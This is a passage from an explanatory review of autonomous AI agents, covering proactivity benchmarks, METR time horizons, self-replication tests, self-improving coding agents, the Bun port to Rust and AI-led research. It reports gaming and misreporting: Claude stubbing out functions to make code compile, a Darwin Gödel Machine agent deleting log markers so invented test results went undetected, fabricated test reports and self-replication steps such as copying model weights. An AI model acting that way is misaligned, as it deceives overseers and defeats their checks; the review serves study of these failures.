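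In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) changed such a description while their agents were running. They put six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with accounts, long-term memories and a limited computing budget. A timer woke each agent at intervals, but at first the agents mostly reacted to messages from people or one another. The underlying software's default prompt called the agent a personal assistant, included the words "You have no independent goals" and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers replaced this text with a description of the agents as artificial life. The number of messages the agents initiated then rose steeply.

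Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the same weeks, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new description from everything else. Their measure is also rough because it counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply would qualify. Still, the timing suggests that prompts can suppress initiative as well as encourage it. If so, an agent's being quiet with an assistant's prompt or busy with an explorer's prompt is poor evidence of whether its model has initiative of its own.

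Even with more initiative, none of the agents earned enough to pay for its computing, and the researchers began giving the agents an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had published, the first income from work that nobody had assigned. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that handles assigned problems well is markedly weaker at finding the problems it would need to solve to keep itself going.

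Other systems also choose their own tasks within limits that people wrote. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody specified a task, so the agent drew its tasks from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, under a policy that ruled out payments, publication and destructive changes. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that such an agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains its goals, even when the prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximise long-term creative impact. These experiments have therefore shown agents filling in the details of a very open request, some of them with considerable invention, but not choosing their own goals in the strict sense.

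### Offering help at the right moment

For someone who uses an agent every day, whether its initiative is welcome matters more than whether it is truly the agent's own. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines a decision as proactive when the agent compares stepping in with staying silent. A timer set by the user does not qualify, even though it starts the interaction, because a rule fixes when it goes off. Under this definition, greenhouse software is proactive when it compares phoning someone at midnight about a slow pump with staying silent.

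*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement in 400 everyday scenarios. Each agent saw a fictional person's recent emails, calendar entries, messages and payments up to a certain moment. It could search that person's files and databases, and then had to take one action or do nothing. For example, if the calendar showed a trip and a file showed that the person had run out of something they needed to take, a reminder might be justified, but the agent wouldn't have permission to buy anything. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and accepted a response only if it was useful, well timed and within the agent's authority. They accepted doing nothing when the situation called for restraint.

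The table shows five of the ten models. The counts, out of 800 responses per model, are calculated from the percentages that Pei and colleagues report.

| Model | Rightly did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Acceptable help | Acceptable in total | Average rounds of searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 182 | 59 | 401 | 583 (73%) | 4.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 200 | 54 | 358 | 558 (70%) | 2.27 |
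| Grok 4.7 | 22 | 7 | 500 | 522 (65%) | 2.70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 0 | 438 | 441 (55%) | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 | 12 | 215 | 243 (30%) | 0.37 |

Even the best-performing model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave unacceptable responses more than a quarter of the time. Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61.2 percent showed too much initiative, either coming too early or going too far. Early interventions were almost three times as common as late ones.

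A test that counted only missed opportunities would have given a misleading ranking of the models. Qwen3.8-27B never missed a chance to help, because it almost always acted. Grok 4.7 gave 99 more acceptable pieces of help than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but also 113 more unacceptable ones, and it rarely held back when it should have. Users may not find the extra help worth the extra unwanted interventions.

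*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, found that agents sometimes failed to start tasks they should have started and sometimes started tasks that weren't needed. One agent failed to start an elderly user's usual morning weather check. Another opened a shopping app and began an order without asking, although nothing in the situation called for it. The test also has a category for agents that carry on after the user has refused their help. In another case, an agent correctly recognised that it was time for the user's weekly clear-out of old screenshots but then failed to operate the phone properly.

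The *HALO* scores warrant some caution because a single annotator judged each response, and people differ over how much interruption they want. A language model also wrote the scenarios, though human reviewers checked them. More fundamentally, the agent ran at moments chosen for it and had to respond each time. An agent in daily use would also have to decide when to look, and one that looks every minute has far more chances to interrupt than one that looks twice a day.

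### Finding out before acting

In *HALO*, an agent usually had to search before it could tell whether help was appropriate. The models that searched least tended to do worse. GPT-OSS-20B averaged about one round of searching for every three responses and had the lowest score. The five proprietary models averaged 2.55 rounds and scored 63 percent, while the five open models averaged 1.21 rounds and scored 48 percent. Reminders were more often acceptable and less often inadequate when the agent had opened the relevant files.

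These are correlations, and stronger models may both search more and make better use of what they find. Claude Opus 5.5 came within about three percentage points of Gemini 3.8 Flash with roughly half the searching, and Grok 4.7 searched more than Opus but did worse. A search is useful only if it could change the decision, as the value-of-information calculation implies, and counting searches doesn't measure that.

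Kozachek and Srivastava found a more surprising failure when they asked agents to write a short file summarising the files in a directory. Although 86 percent of runs produced something, the agent read the office records first in only half. With no task, agents had read the records almost every time and then done very little. The explicit request seems to have made them more productive but less likely to read the records. An agent could loosely satisfy the request by listing file names, but in an admissions office, someone might rely on that summary without knowing that the agent had never opened the records.

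A model's behaviour in a nearly empty test environment was a poor guide to whether it would read files in the offices. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked the ten models in each environment by how often they read beyond the introductory files. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation for producing something was 0.79. The nearly empty environment had only two files beyond the introductory ones, so there was little to measure. An organisation that wants to know whether an agent checks its facts would do better to test it on realistic records.

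Searching too much can also be a fault, because it takes time, costs money and may expose private information. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark that counts a response as correct if the agent used no tool when none was needed. They also describe a "Tool Dexterity Index", which gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. If the greenhouse software had ten opportunities, used the right sensor seven times, misused one twice and overlooked a better one once, it would score (7 − 2 − 0.5)/10 = 0.45. The best use can be hard to identify when the agent couldn't have known in advance what a sensor would show.

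In these tests, the information already existed in a file or a database, whereas the island agents had to produce it by experiment. One of them noticed that a cube thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, and suspected that the cube picked up the agent's speed. It then predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, tested this, and was right. Six of the 13 agents discovered the jumping throw, which Cloos and colleagues had not realised was possible when they built the simulator.

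To test whether the agents' notes contained real knowledge, the researchers deleted every mention of the technique from one agent's memory. They then asked it to throw a block onto the island's highest point as fast as possible. Its time rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The comparison used several runs with the same model and island, so it is good evidence that this agent had learned something useful without being asked.

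The agents also recorded things that were false. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was aerodynamic, although the simulator has no air. Another noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers were among the shortest, and they improved significantly when the researchers deleted the note. An agent that gathers information by itself needs a way to recheck its notes, especially if it rereads them at the start of every session.

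### Why longer tasks are harder

An agent that starts well and knows what it needs may still fail because the job is long. Suppose a job has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the agent fails almost two times in three. It has roughly even odds of completing 13 steps, and an 80 percent chance of completing only four.

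Correcting errors makes the agent much more likely to finish. If it notices and fixes four out of five of its errors, only 1 percent of steps end in an uncorrected error. It then completes the twenty steps 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰), and it has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally serious, but real errors are not. If the greenhouse software misreads the grower's instructions on the first day, it may grow the wrong crop even if it carries out every later step perfectly.

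### Measuring a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how length affects success. Its researchers first time skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the rest of the procedure. A model attempts each task about eight times inside a standard scaffold, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

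*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)ᵏ

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h*, both sides of the equation equal 1 and *p* is one half.

If a model has a horizon of four hours and *k* is 1, it should complete half of the tasks that take a person four hours, a third of those that take eight hours, and 80 percent of those that take one hour. Its 80 percent horizon is one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the 50 and 80 percent horizons for each model. The 80 percent horizon is usually more relevant to someone deciding what to leave an agent to do alone, though it still allows one failure in five.

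The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the agent runs, so an agent might finish a "four-hour" task in twenty minutes. It also doesn't measure initiative, because a person has specified every task. As Presgraves points out, a system could have a very long horizon and never do anything unless someone asked.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. This fits the error arithmetic, since a small reduction in lasting errors greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can finish.

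METR revised its measurements in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's new table listed horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

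The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024, which would mean sevenfold and seventeenfold increases each year. The forum post's figure of about tenfold lies in between, and its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers can locate the point of 50 percent success only if they have enough tasks both shorter and longer than that point. If the five longest tasks in a test each take a person 16 hours, the curve above with *k* equal to 1 would give a horizon of about 24 hours for a model that completes three of them and 64 hours for a model that completes four. One lucky success would therefore add 40 hours to the estimate. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay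 experts to spend days on each one to establish how long people take.

The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation's original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. It therefore looks at other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with weaker data. Software tasks also tend to give quick feedback, because failed tests reveal a mistake at once. In a greenhouse, a mistake made in April may not show until the tomatoes fail in July, which would make it much harder for an agent to correct in time.

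### Tests of the parts of self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running would no longer depend on one owner's machine. The UK AI Security Institute tested parts of this ability in *RepliBench* (2025), using five models available in early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy a model's files out of a weakly protected system. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

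The Institute concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, because success on separate parts under simple security does not show that a model could complete the whole sequence against real defences. Errors also compound here, so an agent with a 50 percent chance at each of four successive stages would complete all four about 6 percent of the time. But the models are old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was less than a fifth of the one METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, so the results are a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 could do.

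## Experiments on AI systems that build software and improve their own performance

### How an agent makes a tool and keeps it

An agent that can write code can make tools for itself. Suppose the greenhouse software often needs to know when a bed will dry out, so it writes a function, a short named piece of code, that takes a bed's number and returns an estimate in hours. It tests the function on last week's readings, where it already knows what happened, and the function wrongly returns that bed 4 dried out in a second, because the sensor had failed and recorded a zero. The software changes the function to ignore zeros, tests it again and saves it with a one-line description. The scaffold then lists the function alongside actions such as "run pump 2", and the software can call it later without working out the method again.

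A saved function does the same thing every time, so it removes the risk of a new mistake each morning. Later functions, such as one that plans a week's watering for every bed, can also build on it. But mistakes are saved too, so if the estimate is too high for sandy soil, every plan that uses it will be wrong until someone notices.

Voyager (Wang and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played the computer game Minecraft, is a well-known early example of an AI system that improved its performance by writing code. A language model proposed a task that suited the agent's situation, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a function to carry it out. The game returned any errors, the model revised the function, and a separate call to the model judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the function in a library for use in later tasks. The researchers set the overall aim of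 discovering as many different things as possible, but the model chose each task and judged its own success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* points out that agents of this kind do not rewrite the machinery that improves them. Voyager added functions to its library but did not change the procedure for writing, checking and storing them.

Live-SWE-Agent (Xia and colleagues, 2025) fixes software bugs and changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls it the first software agent to change its scaffold continuously as it runs. It can make a tool for the particular bug it is fixing, whereas an ordinary coding agent has the same tools for every bug. Someone else still supplies the problem it works on.

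### The port of Bun to Rust

Many agents working at once can build much larger programs. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and many of its crashes and leaks came from code that released memory twice, too early or never. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a then-unreleased Claude model to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

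The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. At the busiest times about 64 copies of Claude worked together. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices by the time the new code replaced the old in the main version. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other copies of Claude. Claude also listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before the rest. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the jobs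 because he thought a copy that has written some code tends to favor accepting it.

At its peak this process produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute, and at first none of it worked. The compiler reported some 16,000 errors, which the scaffold divided among the copies. The copies then ran Bun's existing tests and worked through the failures. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

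Sumner had to intervene in two problems. Within minutes of starting on the full set of files, copies of Claude sharing a folder began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but would have left Bun useless. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

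The agents wrote nearly all of the code, but Sumner decided to move Bun to a new language and to keep the translation close to the original. He also watched the output, corrected the process, read some of the code, checked that the tests had really run and decided when to merge.

Anthropic put the new version into a product, Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, though this doesn't show how well the new version worked. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

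The port also introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work, all since fixed. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Claude translated it into a kind of Rust check that the compiler leaves out of released versions, so the file was missing from the list for users but not for developers. Another regression made Bun fail on some large projects because a placeholder value was 64 instead of 2,048. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks on most systems, did not detect either fault.

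Few projects have as many tests as Bun. Its tests are in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig and Rust versions. The old program also defined the correct behaviour in nearly every case, whereas an agent designing something new has no such reference. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-specified job with one engineer watching, but weaker evidence about work where nobody can define a correct result in advance.

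### Four things a system can improve

According to Sumner, the new version of Bun made Claude Code start 10 percent faster on Linux. In a small way, Claude had improved the software around itself. "Self-improvement" can refer to changes in any of four things:

- *Stored notes* are the text and saved functions that an agent can look up later. The greenhouse software might record that bed 4 drains slowly.
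- *The scaffold* includes the instructions, tools and order of steps around the model. The software might add a step that checks the flow meter after every watering.
- *Training code* is the program that produces a model. A faster version could train the next model more cheaply without changing any model that already exists.
- *Weights* are the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Changing them can alter everything that the model does.

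A grower could read a bad note and delete it, or restore last week's scaffold. Changes to a model's weights are much harder to check, because nobody can tell what a change will do by reading billions of numbers. Weights are also expensive to produce, which helps explain why most experiments have not changed them.

Notes can help an agent a great deal. The island agent took many times longer to reach the highest point after it lost its record of the jumping throw. Sumner's translation guide was also a set of notes, which one copy of Claude wrote for the others. But an agent can't change how it reads, tests or edits without rewriting its scaffold.

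### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Zhang and colleagues started it with a single coding agent, which combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times, adding at most one new agent each time:

1. *Choose a parent from the archive.* The archive holds every working agent so far. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but each existing child lowers an agent's chances. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.
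2. *Propose a change.* The system examines the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and suggests one new feature that might help.
3. *Make the change.* The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. *Test the child.* It first attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, the most promising agents get a further 140.
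5. *Keep or discard it.* A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full set, the increase was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A smaller increase was likely, because the agent that scores highest among many on 50 tasks has usually benefited from luck as well as ability.

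The new features were fairly ordinary. The original editing tool had to replace a whole file to change a single line, and at least two agents tried to fix this. One agent's tool could edit by line number or by matching text, with an elaborate check on how much of the file had changed. Another agent's simpler tool replaced one exact piece of text and made no change if that text was missing or appeared more than once. Many later agents descended from the agent with the simpler tool. Other agents gained the ability to make several attempts at a bug and have a model choose the best, or to look at failed attempts before trying again.

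Keeping the weaker agents mattered, since two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent had lowered the score. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, each agent had to build on the latest one, and one bad change made all later progress harder. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes instead of each agent changing itself, and the scores improved early but soon levelled off. This result is the paper's best evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves as well as at fixing other people's bugs.

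The table shows how well the best agents did with other models and tasks. All scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Agent developed on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original model | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
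| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent that the system developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one it developed on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The improvements with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that a better scaffold can still help when the model it was built around is replaced, though the smaller gain with o3-mini shows that some models benefit much less.

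People made several of the most important choices. Zhang and colleagues chose the coding tests, and the agents could not change the rules for selecting parents or maintaining the archive. The models' weights also stayed fixed. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still scored below the leading commercial agents. The experiments also used old models, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models have since come close to the highest achievable score on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models can do well on tests like this with simple scaffolds, so the same search might gain much less today unless the tasks were harder.

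### When a system games its score

Zhang and colleagues also asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to develop an agent that no longer made up test results. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests, and gave invented results, when it had not run anything.

To detect the false reports, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could earn up to 2 points, and could get the second only if the log showed no imitation. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents because agents had gamed the score more often when they could see it.

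One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 through legitimate changes, including removing claims about tools that the model had not used. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. Despite instructions to leave the log's markers alone, it had removed them, so the checking code could no longer detect test results that the model invented.

The researchers discovered this by examining the agent's code. Judging by the score alone, they would have thought it was their best agent. Agents with high scores are also more likely to become parents, so later agents would have tended to inherit the cheat. A person who checks only the winner after 150 rounds might then find that many of its ancestors had the same fault.

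Claude's empty functions in the Bun port were a similar failure, because they met the easily measured goal of making the code compile but defeated the purpose of that goal. Sumner's later tests would have exposed some of them, but he was also reading the output. Lassiter and Bent report that agents often use shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. They describe one leaderboard that automatically analyses agents' logs to find these shortcuts. Hidden tests and log analysis both help, though an agent that can edit its own logging, like the one above, may remove the evidence needed for the analysis.

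### Successors that change more of the process

Later systems have addressed two limits of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The first is that it chose parents largely by their own scores, which can miss an agent whose descendants perform much better. Suppose one agent solves 40 percent of tasks and its best descendant solves 42 percent, while another solves 35 percent and has a descendant that solves 55 percent. The second family is the better one to continue from. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates an agent's promise from all of its descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains. A drawback is that a new agent has no descendants to measure.

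The other limit was the fixed procedure for making changes. Hyperagents (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also makes this procedure editable. So does the earlier Gödel Agent (Yin and colleagues), which changes its own program while the program is running. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, making the procedure editable has produced gains in more than one kind of task. In the greenhouse, the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the watering program, and Hyperagents could also rewrite the method for choosing which changes to try next.

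When a system can change only its tools, a flawed test leads to flawed tools. The risk is greater if the system can also change how it looks for improvements, because it may become better at finding flaws in the test. It still needs a way to judge which changes are better, and if it could edit that too, it could raise its score without improving anything else.

### Improving the code that trains models

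AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that solve problems posed by people, rather than its own scaffold. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores each version. Gemini models suggest changes, the scoring program tests them, and a database similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps promising versions as starting points for further changes.

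Google reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources, which is a great deal of computing at Google's scale. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which reduced the total training time by 1 percent. These figures come from the company, and outsiders cannot check them without access to its data centres.

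The second result creates a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models and helped to train Gemini, but the loop is weak. Speeding up the routine by 23 percent cut training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of that time. Even eliminating it would have saved only about 5 percent. Faster training also does not by itself make the next model better at finding speedups.

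Anthropic has a similar test that it repeats with each new model. It gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

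Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, and that nobody should expect real training to become 52 times as fast. The increase from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup on the same task is more informative. The comparison with people shows only how long a person takes to reach a 4-fold speedup, not the best speedup a person could eventually achieve. Anthropic also set the goal, wrote the checks and reported the results. If the checks had a gap, a program might have run faster by skipping some of the work.

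None of these experiments gave a system control over its own weights. Zhang and colleagues describe possible agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they didn't attempt this because of the computing required and the added complexity. A model that trained a better successor would arguably have built another system instead of improving itself, since its own weights would not change. The practical effect could be the same if the successor took over its work.

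### From optimising code to doing research

Besides making code faster, AI researchers have to choose a question, design experiments and judge whether the results mean anything. Anthropic tried to hand more of this work to AI in a project published in April 2026. The project studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

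The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Anthropic measured success by how much of a performance gap they recovered:

recovered share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would recover half the gap.

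Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent using 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000 of computing. With the example numbers above, those results would be 64.6 and 79.4 percent. The agents had far more time, since two people working normal hours would put in about 80 hours in a week. Still, $18,000 is modest for a research project, and the agents designed every experiment.

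Anthropic notes that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. This suggests that some of the gain may have been specific to the small models, a little like an agent that does well on Polyglot but gains much less on SWE-bench. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made the project unusually suitable for agents because they could try an idea, get a score and try another.

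Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

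Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers made a mistake in one moment out of ten, and the rest resembled the second set, a model that scored 64 percent on the first set and 20 percent on the second would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time. The comparison is useful for tracking progress between models but does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The judge was also a model, and it might rate suggestions that sound like its own more highly.

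### Measuring how much research AI does

Some evidence comes from companies' ordinary work rather than tests. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines of code are not always better. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company suspects this estimate is also somewhat high.

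In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which Epoch AI developed. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3 it does large portions under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

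Anthropic examined its internal Slack messages and other work records. It concluded that 26 percent of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and it found nothing at AL5.

Under the definition of AL4, a person still supplies the task, so Anthropic's word for the level, "leads", can easily give the wrong impression. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses an even stronger word, "drives". If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude investigates and fixes the fault under supervision, the work can count as AL4 even though Claude did not decide that the run was worth saving or what the model was for.

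The percentage also depends on how the work is divided and weighted. Counting every small repair as one task could give a different result from weighting tasks by hours or importance. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A rise from below 1 to 26 percent is large enough that some real change seems likely, but the exact level is harder to trust until other people can apply the scale to the same records.

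Even if AI led a large share of the work, that would not show that the process could continue on its own. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judge that the feedback loops in which AI helps build better AI are not yet self-sustaining. Anthropic similarly writes that it has not reached the point where a system could design and develop its own successor. One reason is that speeding up one stage of the work creates a backlog at another. Anthropic's engineers now have more code than they can easily review, and its staff have more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. Claude also reviews code, but Anthropic found that an automatic review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

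## Tests of AI systems acting in the physical world

An agent that writes a bad program can usually restore the previous version and try again within minutes, but physical mistakes can rarely be undone so easily. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey of systems that sense and change the physical world, notes that a spilled chemical, a damaged component or a contaminated sample may be expensive or impossible to restore. An agent that handles such things has to consider both how likely each action is to succeed and whether it could recover from a mistake.

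### Why physical action is harder

A language model can correctly explain how to pick up a glass even when the robot it controls cannot judge the glass's weight or detect when it starts to slip. Sensors capture only part of the situation, and acting to learn more can change that situation. For example, a robot that squeezes a tomato to test its ripeness may bruise it.

Information can also arrive too late. *Physical AI* compares three commercial robot hands, including the Sharpa Wave. Touch data from the Sharpa Wave's fingertips takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to arrive, while the hand's joints receive 500 commands a second. The controller therefore sends 10 to 25 commands before it can react to a slip.

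Hardware also wears out. Sharpa rates the hand's touch-sensitive skin for more than 100,000 cycles under load. At one firm grip every ten seconds, a robot working nonstop would reach that number in less than 12 days. Wear can also be mistaken for a software fault. If a camera mount comes loose and the robot starts missing its target, retraining the model on the new images may improve results for a while, but it teaches the model to compensate for a machine that is still deteriorating.

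Finally, physical trials are slow. If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the one that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, its developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, those trials would take 250 hours, and a substantial change to the software would require new ones. Developers can run many more trials in simulation, but *Physical AI* warns that success there does not establish that a robot is reliable enough for real use.

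### From fixed automation to goals

*Physical AI* describes a progression from fixed automation through feedback control and adaptive robotics to goal-directed agency. In the greenhouse, a pump that runs for ten minutes every morning is fixed automation. A pump that stops when the soil is wet enough uses feedback control. An adaptive machine could switch to another pipe when the usual one is blocked, but it would still choose from a limited set of responses. A goal-directed system would receive a goal, such as growing healthy tomatoes, and work out what to do from the state of the greenhouse.

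The survey presents this as a continuum, since one machine can be at different stages for different parts of its job. Progress along the continuum does not reduce human involvement at the same rate. In a "lights-out" factory, nobody normally works on the production floor, but people still supervise and maintain the machines and deal with exceptions. The experiments below also needed human work, often in the preparation.

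### Early automated laboratories

Laboratories suit AI agents because many lab instruments already take commands from computers and return measurements. Coscientist (2023) combined the language model GPT-4 with tools for searching scientific literature, reading equipment manuals, running code and operating laboratory machines. It planned and ran two well-known chemical reactions, though people moved the sample plates between machines by hand. ChemCrow, from the same period, gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that such systems can automate some of the steps between designing an experiment and learning from it, within a limited set of equipment.

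*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, which made inorganic powders and depended less on language models. Software chose recipes using computed properties and earlier publications, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument examined the product. If a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another. The paper reports that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

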